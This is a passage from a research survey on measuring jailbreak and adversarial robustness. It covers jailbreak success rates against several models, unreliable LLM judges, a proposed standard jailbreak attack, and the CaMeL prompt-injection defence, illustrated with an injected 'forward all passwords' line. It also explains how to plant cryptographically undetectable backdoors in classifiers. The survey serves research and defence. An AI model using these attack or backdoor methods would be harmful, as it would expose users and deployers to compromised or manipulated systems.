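A model can lower its attack success rate by declining to answer more often. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) distinguished this from resistance to attack in three Anthropic models: Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the newer Fable 5.1. Franco ran two attacks on all three models with the same 7,826 harmful requests. One was TAP, and the other persuasively rewrote each request once, without feedback. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models from different companies classified the reply as harmful.

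| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| TAP, all attempts | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| TAP, attempts that got a reply | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, all attempts | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Persuasion, attempts that got a reply | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Across all attempts, TAP succeeded far less often against Fable 5 than against Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got a reply, it did about equally well against both. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage against TAP comes mostly from not replying. With persuasion, however, the gaps between models remain when unanswered attempts are left out. Persuasion succeeded most often against Fable 5.1, the newest of the three.

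A harmful request that gets no reply does no harm, so the rate over all attempts better describes the protection a model gives. The rate among replies is also useful because it describes what happens once an attacker gets a reply. However, it doesn't compare the models on identical prompts, because they may have replied to different ones. If Fable 5 ignored the most dangerous attempts and Opus 4.8 answered them, Opus 4.8's rate would cover dangerous prompts that Fable 5's leaves out.

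Franco also added Fable 5.1 months later and used a newer model to attack it, so some of the increase may come from a stronger attacker. Franco considers the direction of the change better supported than its size.

Static attacks such as encodings and fixed templates succeeded in at most 0.2% of nearly 47,000 attempts on each of the two models tested against them. The adaptive attacks mostly succeeded within their first two steps, and Franco suggests that extra steps help an attacker little. But TAP searched only three levels deep here, and no people took part, so a longer or more skilled attack might still do better.

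### Who decides that an attack worked?

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the model gives the wrong label, which a program can check. AgentDojo can similarly check whether an email was sent. Most jailbreaks require a judgment about whether the reply is harmful, and evaluators usually use another language model to make it.

The judge's errors can push the score either way, as with the reconstructed faces in tests of model inversion. An evaluator who doesn't know how often the judge is wrong can't treat the score as an upper or lower bound. Nasr and colleagues avoided false successes by checking all their successful attacks by hand.

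Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, compared judges with human labels on 6,642 replies from four open models. They first drew a sample that was half harmful and half harmless, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Many judges did hardly better than that, and one was right only 45% of the time on a Llama model's replies to plain harmful requests.

They also measured a judge's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random harmful reply above a random harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For one judge and one model, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack. At 0.48, the judge does slightly worse than chance, and changing the score threshold cannot fix that.

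These results come from a difficult selection. People labelled only replies that a first judge had already flagged as harmful, so the sample left out most of the obvious refusals, which judges recognise easily. The judges would look better on all replies. But the flagged replies are the ones that an evaluator counts as successes, so errors on them matter most. By the paper's counts, people agreed that 1,437 of the 6,642 were harmful, or about 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the other way round, but its description of the ratings fits the counts.)

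An attack that makes many attempts benefits most from such errors. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand, and its errors are independent. After 10,000 harmless replies, the chance of at least one false success is

$$1 - 0.999^{10000} \approx 99.995\%.$$

One of the attacks in the study, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of each request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before Schwinn and colleagues corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

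They recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request. If a fraction $p$ of flagged replies is really harmful and the errors are independent, then $K$ flagged replies include at least one harmful one with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^K.$$

With $p = 0.22$, one flagged reply gives 22% confidence that the attack worked, and ten give about 92%. The 92% figure assumes that the judge's errors are independent, but a judge may make the same mistake about every reply to a particular request.

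Using several judges does not reliably solve the problem. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. Franco used newer and stronger models as judges, but they disagreed widely. The strictest judge confirmed 20.0% of the attempts that reached the panel, and the most lenient 66.5%. Across both attacks, the success rate against Opus 4.8 was 10.4% if one judge's vote was enough to count an attempt as a success, 5.8% if it took four votes, and 1.4% if it took all five. Fable 5 was the most robust model under every rule, but the order of the other two depended on how many votes Franco required.

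Even simpler choices can change a score. *INFUSE* (2026), a prompt-injection benchmark, reports an average attack success rate of 19.6% when a language model judges success and 15.4% when a fixed rule does. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was only 3.2%, but *INFUSE* warns against reading this as robustness, because a spending limit cut the model's runs short.

### A standard jailbreak test

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) surveyed 373 studies and found no safety test that developers apply consistently to the leading models. Organisations differ in their threat models, judges and the number of attempts they allow, so their scores are hard to compare.

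AutoAttack made scores for image classifiers easier to compare, and Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, propose a similar standard for jailbreaks. They set out six requirements. The attack should:

- need no access to the model's internals;
- adjust to the target using its responses;
- transfer to other models and requests;
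- run at reasonable cost;
- need little manual work to set up;
- produce replies that are really harmful, not just replies that avoid a refusal.

They built an automatic attack to meet all six requirements, and it generally beat earlier methods given the same number of attempts. Meeting the fifth would make it much easier to use than the methods of Nasr and colleagues, which take expert effort for each defence.

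The attack learns from a judge's scores, so it can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Limbach and colleagues used human labels to check this and found that judges can overstate success by up to 213%. Their attack still beat the strongest alternative after correcting for this, though only one person did the labelling. Versions of the attack trained on one model worked less well on models with very different robustness.

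Access is another obstacle. OpenAI suspended the researchers' account during early experiments, even though they had a research grant for this kind of testing, and they decided not to attack Anthropic's models for similar reasons. A standard test is of limited use if independent researchers cannot run it on the most widely used models.

A standard attack may also be too weak for a particular defence. Against Circuit Breakers, the proposed attack succeeded on 62% of the requests it was trained on, while Nasr and colleagues reported 100%. The requests and judges differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, an evaluator who relied on the standard attack might have concluded that the defence stops more than a third of harmful requests. Nasr and colleagues also warn against designing defences to beat automated attacks, which was already a danger with AutoAttack. AI agents now write attack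 algorithms that could help keep a standard attack up to date, but designers would still have an incentive to build defences around it.

### Stopping casual misuse

A defence that an expert could break is still useful to a developer who wants to reduce harmful replies across millions of ordinary conversations, because most people who try to misuse a model don't run a search of 800 queries. Nasr and colleagues grant that filters are easy to install and can block unsophisticated attacks, so they are useful as part of a larger defence. Franco's results support this, since old tricks with encodings and templates now almost never work on the models tested against them.

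That is a claim about a narrower threat model, and static attacks can test it if they resemble what casual users try. *RAISED* makes a claim of this kind. But if an expert finds and publishes an attack that works, casual attackers can copy it, and a list of attacks compiled before the defence came out won't contain it. Evaluators would have to keep adding new attacks to the list and repeating the test.

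Blocking casual attacks can also make agents much less useful to legitimate users. In *AutoDojo*, the filters PIGuard and Protect AI cut the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half. On Claude Haiku 4.5, users would have accepted that loss for little added protection against the static attack, which succeeded only 0.3% of the time without any defence.

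## What can certify robustness, and what does a certificate leave out?

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a classifier can have an adversarial example for every input and still withstand every attack that anyone without a secret key can run in a reasonable time.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor. With a secret key, the company can slightly change any application to get whatever answer it wants from the classifier. The bank wants to test for a backdoor before it uses the classifier.

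In one construction, the company adds a digital signature check to the classifier. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature for a message, but anyone can check it with a public key. The check treats part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature, and overrides the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. In a CIFAR-10 image, a 512-bit signature would fit into the lowest bits of 512 pixel values, and inserting it would change each value by at most 1/255.

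In the other two constructions, the company plants the backdoor in the random weights of a network with one hidden layer. It runs the normal training procedure on the normal data, but draws the hidden weights from a distribution with a secret pattern. All three constructions depend on assumptions from cryptography and complexity theory.

| Backdoor | Works on | What the tester can see | Assumption |
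|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Any classifier | Answers to queries | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to invert) |
| Random cosine units | Networks with one hidden layer | Weights, architecture and training data | Certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case |
| Random ReLU units | Networks with one hidden layer | The same | Finding a planted clique in a random graph is hard on average |

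A tester who reads the code might notice the signature check, since the construction doesn't hide it. But without the key, the tester still cannot efficiently find an input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ. If the original was perfectly robust, every practical white-box attack on the backdoored version will almost certainly fail, even though every input has an adversarial example.

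The random-weight backdoors are hidden even from testers who can see the whole model, but they are easier to copy. To activate the cosine version, the company adds the same secret vector to any input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can recover the vector by subtraction.

Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a roadblock to certifying the robustness of a given classifier. An efficient method that could prove the original classifier robust, and never proved anything false, would distinguish it from its backdoored copy, which is not robust. So no such method can exist when the copy is undetectable. If the method can only query the classifier, this applies to every classifier.

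The result does not rule out proofs for networks designed to be easy to certify, if the tester can read their weights. It also doesn't show that honest training produces such backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the bank could demand proof that the company ran the agreed training procedure with properly random numbers. Or the bank could build a new classifier that adds noise to the inputs of the one it received and averages the answers. That removes the backdoor's effect only if the noise is large enough compared with the change that activates it.

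### Proving something about every allowed input

An attack runs the model on one input at a time, while a verifier bounds the model's output over all allowed inputs. Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least compute, tracks a lower and upper bound on each unit's value.

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(a) = \max(a, 0)$:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad \text{margin} = h_1 - h_2 - b.$$

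The margin is the correct class's logit minus the other one, so the network is robust at an input if the margin stays positive for every allowed change. Let both inputs be 0.5 and the $\ell_\infty$ budget be 0.1, so that each input can lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Their sum is then between 0.8 and 1.2, and so is $h_1$. Their difference is between −0.2 and 0.2, which puts $h_2$ between 0 and 0.2. It follows that

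$$h_1 - h_2 \;\ge\; 0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6.$$

If $b = 0.5$, the margin is at least 0.1, which proves that no allowed change alters the answer.

The bound of 0.6 is too pessimistic. It combines the lowest $h_1$, which requires both inputs to be 0.4, with the highest $h_2$, which requires $x_1$ to be 0.6. A tighter relaxation keeps track of how the units depend on the inputs. Between −0.2 and 0.2, the ReLU curve never rises above the straight line joining its endpoints, so $h_2 \le 0.5(x_1 - x_2) + 0.1$. Since $h_1$ is exactly $x_1 + x_2$ here,

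$$h_1 - h_2 \;\ge\; 0.5x_1 + 1.5x_2 - 0.1 \;\ge\; 0.7.$$

Exact verification handles the two sides of the bend separately. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, then $h_1 - h_2 = 2x_2$, which is at least 0.8. If $x_1 < x_2$, then $h_2 = 0$ and $h_1$ is at least 0.8. The true minimum is therefore 0.8, which the network reaches when both inputs are 0.4.

| Method | Lower bound on $h_1 - h_2$ | Margin if $b = 0.65$ | Margin if $b = 0.75$ |
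|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.6 | At least −0.05: no proof | At least −0.15: no proof |
| Linear relaxation | 0.7 | At least 0.05: robust | At least −0.05: no proof |
| Exact | 0.8 | At least 0.15: robust | At least 0.05: robust |

### Why exact verification is hard

Only $h_2$ could fall on either side of the bend, so there were two cases. With 100 such units there can be $2^{100}$ cases, or about $10^{30}$. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that this difficulty is fundamental by proving that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their proof relates verification to the satisfiability of logical formulas, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*.

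A ReLU network can encode a logical formula. If three inputs are each 0 or 1, then $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2 - x_3)$ computes "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or $x_3$", since it is 1 when at least one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. Replacing $x_1$ with $1 - x_1$ gives "not $x_1$". A network can combine many such clauses and give a wrong answer only when all of them hold, with extra units to rule out inputs strictly between 0 and 1. Finding an adversarial example for this network then means finding values that satisfy the formula.

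Modern verifiers use relaxations to settle as many cases as possible and split only the rest, but their running time can still grow exponentially with the size of the network. De Palma (2026) reports in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that verifiers can't certify adversarially trained networks in a reasonable time, so researchers train networks to be easy to verify. This certified training lowers an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Interval bounds, the loosest kind, have worked better in training than tighter ones because they change more smoothly as the weights change. The best recent methods combine interval bounds with adversarial examples.

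### Networks with a limited slope

Another approach limits how quickly the network's output can change. A function is $L$-Lipschitz if its output never moves more than $L$ times as far as its input. For a classifier whose logits have this property under the $\ell_2$ norm, no change smaller than

$$R = \frac{\text{margin}}{L\sqrt{2}}$$

can alter the answer. A margin of 1 with $L = 1$ gives a radius of about 0.71, and the calculation takes only one ordinary run of the network. Unlike CLEVER's estimated slope, $L$ is a proven limit.

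Multiplying the limits for the individual layers gives a limit for the whole network, but it is usually too large to be useful. Twenty layers that can each double a distance give $L = 2^{20}$, or about a million. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, as *LiST* (2026) notes. Designers therefore build every layer with a constant of at most 1, often using orthogonal matrices, which preserve distances.

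Brau and colleagues compare an ordinary network with a Lipschitz-bounded one on the same CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network's margin was 10.2, but it fell to zero within an $\ell_2$ distance of about 0.07. The bounded network had a certified radius of about 0.24. A large margin is therefore weak evidence of robustness without a limit on the slope.

### Randomised smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives a tight analysis of a method that works with any classifier. The method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel, runs the classifier on many noisy copies of the image, and takes the majority class. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original.

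Suppose the original classifier gives the majority class with probability at least $p$ under the noise, where $p$ is above one half. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every change with an $\ell_2$ size below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function $\Phi$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16.

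The proof works because changing the image by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. If $\delta$ is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so most of the vote must stay the same. The worst case is a classifier whose answer switches at a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. Even then, the majority class keeps a probability of at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

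In the example, a change of size 0.5 leaves this probability at 0.91 or more, and no change smaller than 1.16 can bring it down to one half. The argument does not depend on the original classifier's gradients, so masking them cannot inflate the radius.

The guarantee is statistical because nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a large network. As *RRISE* (2026) describes, the evaluator counts the votes and uses the Clopper–Pearson method to find a lower confidence bound on $p$. If every vote goes to the same class and the evaluator accepts a 0.1% risk that this bound is too high, 1,000 votes certify a radius of 1.23 at $\sigma = 0.5$, and 100,000 votes certify 1.91.

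At that risk, the expected number of false certificates on a test set of 10,000 images is at most about ten. This error comes from the evaluator's random draws, and the evaluator can control its size. If the bound on $p$ is correct, the guarantee covers every change within the radius, including those from attacks not yet invented.

According to *RRISE*, certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with up to 100,000 samples each takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. More noise increases the radius for a given $p$ but makes the images harder to classify.

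Smoothing can use the same components as DiffPure. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) draws 100,000 noise samples for each CIFAR-10 image, removes the noise with an existing diffusion model, and classifies the results with an ordinary network. The vote over these classifications provides the proof that DiffPure lacked. The proof holds even if the diffusion model removes the noise badly, though the radius would be smaller.

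### Certificates and attack scores at the same budget

On CIFAR-10, the best lower bounds on robust accuracy, from certificates, are far below the best scores under attack:

| Budget | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 40.39% | 73.71% |
| $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 70.7% | 87.28% |

The 40.39% is for SortNet, a Lipschitz-bounded network, and is the highest figure in a comparison in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026). *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports the 70.7%, obtained by smoothing a classifier based on a diffusion model. That figure comes from 512 test images, so its 95% interval is about four points either way.

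The 73.71% is the leading RobustBench figure from May 2026. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a highest score of 75.28% under AutoAttack alone and is also the source of the 87.28%.

It would be wrong to conclude that attacks overestimate robustness by 33 points at the $\ell_\infty$ budget, because the two figures describe different networks. Melis and colleagues provide a fairer comparison. They trained two networks with the same seven-layer architecture. One had adversarial training, and the other learned from it while also training on interval bounds. These are the results at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255:

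| Network | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 73.55% | 41.99% | About 0% |
| Certified training | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The second network's robust accuracy on these images is between 35.84% and 36.69%, so AutoAttack's estimate was almost exactly right. The first network's robust accuracy could be anywhere between about zero and 41.99%. Its certified lower bound is an extrapolation, since Melis and colleagues tried only ten images and the verifier proved none of them robust within 1,000 seconds each.

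Certified training therefore produced a network we know far more about, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 20 points. The adversarially trained network may well be more robust, but nobody can prove it. When the architecture is held fixed, the best attack score is only about six points higher than the best certified score, so much of the 33-point difference probably comes from network size and training data. The leading attack-tested networks are much larger, and Brau and colleagues report that one of them was trained on 300 million generated images.

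Larger networks are also improving deterministic certificates. On CIFAR-10, the Lipschitz-bounded network in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) had a certified accuracy of 81.7% at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.14, 68.6% at 0.28 and 55.8% at 0.42. Chen and colleagues' smoothed classifier did better, with 82.2% at 0.25, but its certificates are statistical and require running the model many times. On ImageNet, a two-billion-parameter version of LipNeXt had 22.4% certified accuracy at a budget of 1, compared with 14.2% for an earlier method. Even at that size, it classified only 41.0% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly.

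### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only the changes in its threat model, so a network certified under the $\ell_2$ norm may still fail on a slightly rotated image.

A certificate shows that a model's answer is stable, but a stable answer can still be wrong. If a model confidently mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a valid certificate guarantees that it will make the same mistake on every nearby image. Certified accuracy excludes such mistakes because test images have labels. A deployed system can also compute a certificate for each new image, but these images have no labels, so the certificate doesn't show whether the answer is right.

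The test set's certificates don't cover new images either. The share of certified images in a test set estimates the share among new images of the same kind, within sampling error. The estimate may be far off for images from a different camera or of different scenes.

Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In single precision, starting from 100 million, adding 1 and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. A verifier may therefore calculate a slightly positive margin for an input on which the deployed network's margin is negative.

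In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) developed an efficient search for inputs that violate the guarantees of a supposedly exact verifier. They also built networks for which a relaxation-based verifier gives wrong results. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports an adversarial example within the certified radius of an unaltered test image. It proposes interval arithmetic as a remedy, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up so that the true value stays between them.

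Programming and design errors can do more damage than rounding. Brau and colleagues describe how Tobler and colleagues used formal methods to check a certifier's code and found exploitable faults in the original implementation of GloRo, a Lipschitz-based method. In one demonstration, the code certified a model as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.58, but attacks found adversarial examples within that radius for more images than the code had left uncertified.

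A common way to calculate a layer's Lipschitz constant also approaches the true value from below. If the constant is 2 and the calculation stops at 1.8, the certified radius is 11% too large. Other methods approach the constant from above, which makes the radius too small but safe.

Attacks are useful for finding such errors. One adversarial example inside a deterministically certified radius proves that there is an error in the theorem, the code or the arithmetic. Such an example is weaker evidence of an error when the classifier is smoothed, because a small share of its certificates may be false by chance.

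### Guarantees from the design of an agent

These methods are hard to apply to language models. Most language models are transformers, whose attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They describe certificates for text classifiers that cover a limited number of edits to the input, but a prompt injection is not limited to a few edits.

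CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids having to prove anything about how a language model responds to an attack. Instead, it limits what the attack can affect. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes two language models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that runs the agent's plan:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. It does not see the emails, web pages or other outside material.
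2. A quarantined model reads the outside material and extracts information from it. It cannot use any tools.
3. The interpreter carries out the plan and labels each value to keep track of where it came from. Before each tool call, it checks these labels against security policies.

Suppose a user asks the agent to find a colleague's address in some meeting notes and send the colleague a report. The privileged model plans to read the notes, extract the address and send the report. If an attacker has added "also forward all passwords" to the notes, the quarantined model may follow this instruction, but it has no tools and cannot add a step to the plan.

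The attacker may still get the quarantined model to return a different address. Separating the two models doesn't prevent this, so CaMeL also needs the labels. A policy can block the agent from sending a private report to an address that came from an untrusted document. But it might also block the report when the address is genuine, and the agent would fail to do what the user asked.

The guarantee that injected text can't change the plan holds however persuasive the text is and however many times the attacker tries. But it requires the interpreter to work correctly, the policies to forbid the right things, and the user's request to be trustworthy. It therefore offers no protection against a jailbreak, in which the user is the attacker.

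CaMeL also does not guarantee that the information it returns is true. If the user asks for a summary of hotel reviews, a malicious review can make the summary favour a particular hotel. The agent has followed its plan and may have broken no policy, but the user could still book the wrong hotel. *CaMeLoT* points out that an injection can alter the value of a variable, and that policies restrict how the agent uses that value but do not check whether it is accurate.

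Tests on AgentDojo support the design. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of the suite's prompt injections while agents completed a comparable share of their tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL as substantially more secure there than spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, with a modest loss of usefulness. These attack-based scores cannot show that the interpreter has no bugs or that its policies cover every harmful action. The loss of usefulness may also be greater on harder tasks, such as those on which Wang and colleagues found no defence that was both secure and useful.

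## How much is surviving an attack worth, and how should it be reported?

A failed attack can be evidence that a defence is robust, but it isn't proof. The evidence is weaker the more often the same attack fails against defences that are not robust.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 defences are robust, meaning their true robust accuracy is close to the figure their designers report, and the other 900 are weak. An attack that exposes 20% of weak defences catches 180. The survivors are 100 robust defences and 720 weak ones, so a survivor has a 12% chance of being robust, barely more than the 10% before the test. An attack that exposes 95% of weak defences leaves only 45, and a survivor's chance of being robust rises to 69%.

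If $r$ is the probability of robustness before the test, and $w$ is the attack's power, the share of weak defences it exposes, then

$$P(\text{robust} \mid \text{survived}) = \frac{r}{r + (1-r)(1-w)}.$$

| Power of the attack | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12% | 56% |
| 50% | 18% | 67% |
| 80% | 36% | 83% |
| 95% | 69% | 95% |
| 99% | 92% | 99% |

The 10% is only an illustration, but a low starting point is reasonable for a new kind of defence, because all thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked in 2020 did much worse than reported. Existing attacks are also weak against new defences. Carlini estimated in 2018 that well over half of more than 200 papers on defences had already offered one that worked against an attacker limited to existing algorithms, so surviving those algorithms did little to distinguish a new defence from earlier ones.

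### Attacks with the same blind spot

A second attack helps only if it exposes weak defences that the first one missed. Suppose 100 defences are robust and 900 are weak, and two attacks each expose 60% of the weak ones. If the attacks fail independently, 144 weak defences survive both, and a survivor has a 41% chance of being robust. If both attacks miss the same defences, 360 weak ones survive, and the chance is 22%, the same as after one attack.

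Gradient attacks often fail on the same defences, because a defence that flattens the gradient stops all of them. Carlini and colleagues give the example of the Basic Iterative Method, which is nearly identical to PGD but lacks its random first step. They recommend pairing either one with a different kind of attack, and reporting a short table of varied, carefully tuned attacks instead of a long table of similar ones.

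### Power depends on the type of defence

An attack's success against one type of defence may be a poor guide to its success against another. RobustBench shows this for AutoAttack by listing a network's accuracy under it alongside the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved. On several adversarially trained networks, designers also ran another attack, MultiTargeted, which lowered the accuracy AutoAttack had found by at most 0.13 points. AutoAttack did much worse when designers added an unusual component to such a network. Examples are MeanSparse, which sets some of the network's internal features to their average value, and a neural ODE block, which computes its output by solving a differential equation.

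| Addition | Network without it, lowest known | With it, AutoAttack | With it, lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on a 2024 network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on a 2023 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

All three additions seemed to improve robustness under AutoAttack. But BPDA on the MeanSparse networks, and a transfer attack from the original network on the neural ODE, brought all three scores below those of the networks the additions were meant to improve. An evaluator who trusted AutoAttack because of its record with plain adversarially trained networks would have drawn the wrong conclusion each time.

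The evaluator therefore needs to estimate how powerful the attack is against this particular design. One way to get evidence is to plant adversarial examples, as Zimmermann and colleagues do. Carlini and colleagues also suggest trying a new attack on defences that others have broken, and on models the evaluator has deliberately made vulnerable.

### A network whose score has held up

The best-known case of survival is an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from *cifar10 challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), a public contest. The organisers kept the weights secret at first, then released them in December 2017 and invited white-box attacks with a budget of 8/255. (This does not seem to be the network behind the 45.8% in their original paper, as its accuracy on unaltered images is slightly different.)

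| Date | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | PGD, 20 steps | 47.04% |
| August 2018 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 44.71% |
| August 2018 | PGD, 20 steps, 10 random starts | 45.21% |
| October 2019 | MultiTargeted | 44.03% |
| March 2020 | AutoAttack | 44.04% |

Athalye and colleagues reported 47% accuracy under attack in 2018. Later attacks lowered this by three points, mostly within nine months of the weights' release. MultiTargeted, an attack from *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019), changes the loss that PGD uses. Its result differs from AutoAttack's by one image in 10,000. RobustBench still lists 44.04% as the lowest known accuracy.

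This is much better evidence than the same score from an untested design. Attackers had the weights and a public leaderboard, and several of their methods had drastically lowered the scores of other defences. The original claim was also modest, since the network already misclassified more than half the images under attack.

But MultiTargeted and AutoAttack both rely mainly on gradients, so their close agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Square, the only attack in AutoAttack that doesn't use gradients, left 53.10% accuracy when run alone. If the network has adversarial examples that gradients don't lead to, Square may be too weak to find them. The lack of progress since 2020 may also reflect a lack of interest, now that RobustBench's leading network scores 73.71%.

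Mądry and colleagues' handwritten-digit network shows that a reported score can be nearly right even with some masking. In Croce and Hein's tests at a budget of 0.3, Square reduced the network's accuracy to 88.56%, two points lower than either version of APGD did. Square is a black-box attack and APGD is white-box, so this result is a warning sign of masking. But AutoAttack as a whole reduced accuracy only to 88.50%, and MultiTargeted to 88.36%. As far as anyone has shown, the reported 89.62% was only slightly too high.

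### The comparison with ciphers

Nobody has proved that AES, the standard cipher for protecting data, is secure. People trust it largely because cryptographers have attacked it for more than twenty years without finding a practical way to break it. *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, which describes a contest between image classifiers and attacks, argues that the real test of a model's robustness is likewise how well it withstands attacks designed against it. In the contest, attackers could query individual models and adapt to them, while defenders adapted to the strongest attacks.

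The comparison with cryptography holds when a defence's design is public and skilled people have tried hard to break it. Cryptographers have broken many other ciphers, so their failure to break AES is stronger evidence of its security than the failure of an untested attack method would be. A long record of failed attacks can give similar support to a defence such as adversarial training.

But attackers have studied most defences far less than they have studied AES. Carlini and colleagues counted only one paper that re-evaluated earlier defences for every ten that proposed a new one. Everyone who uses AES runs the same algorithm, so each failed attack is evidence of security for all of them. A newly trained network has its own weights, so failed attacks on earlier networks are evidence of its robustness only if they apply to its design and training method.

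A cipher also has a secret key that the attacker doesn't know, whereas a white-box attacker knows everything about a classifier except any random choices it makes when it runs. A defender can add a replaceable secret, but Carlini and colleagues also require that nobody can extract it through queries. Adding a fixed random vector to a network's output would fail this requirement, because an attacker could recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

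Cipher designers build in a safety margin by repeating the scrambling step more times than known attacks seem to require. Cryptographers then attack versions with fewer repetitions to see how much margin remains. They treat any method faster than trying every key as a weakness, even if it would take far too long to use. Image classifiers have no comparable margin. Even RobustBench's leading network is already wrong on 26% of images under known attacks, and any better attack would raise that figure.

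Carlini and colleagues consider robustness certificates for a test set weaker than proofs that a cryptographic algorithm is correct, because the certificates don't cover new images. An attacker can also use cryptography to hide a backdoor in a model from every efficient test.

### What to report

A robustness claim should start with a threat model that others can test. Athalye and colleagues found that labels such as "white-box" and "grey-box" meant different things in different papers. They recommend listing what the attacker knows about the architecture, weights, training algorithm, training data and test-time randomness. If the weights are secret, the threat model should also specify whether the attacker can query the model and what output it returns. They think any convincing threat model must at least give the attacker query access and knowledge of the architecture and training algorithm.

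A robustness claim should be specific, such as 90% accuracy against a white-box attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031. Carlini and colleagues warn that a claim without a threat model is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. They also ask for accuracy on unaltered images, because a defence that ruins it may be useless. If the defence can reject inputs, the report should show how accuracy on unaltered images changes as it rejects more of them.

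The adaptive attack should come after the designers have finished the defence. If they change the defence in response to an attack, running the same attack again is not a fair test, because they have tuned the new version against it. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to measuring accuracy on test data, which researchers should not use to improve the model. For the same reason, Carlini and colleagues advise against testing an adversarially trained network only with the attack used in its training.

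An attack also needs to run for long enough. To check this, Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and seeing whether the attack finds more adversarial examples. At a budget of 8/255, white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps if each step changes a pixel by 1/255. But Carlini and colleagues know of one case that needed a million steps, and black-box attacks can take over 100,000 queries. Evaluators should plot the attack's success against the number of steps, and report every setting and how they chose it.

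For a randomised defence, they recommend first fixing the random choices and running the attack again. If it still fails, the problem is probably the attack itself rather than the randomness. They also recommend checking that the attack works on the undefended model. Evaluators of language models should do the same.

The score should count the worst result for each input over all the attacks. This gives a tighter upper bound on robustness and prevents a common but uninformative comparison, in which defence A does better against one attack and defence B does better against another. When designers compare their defence with an older one, they should use the older one's score under the strongest attack anyone has tried. If later work reduced its accuracy from 99% to 80%, they should use 80%. Carlini adds that it is unfair to compare a new defence's score under fixed attacks with an old defence's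 score under adaptive ones.

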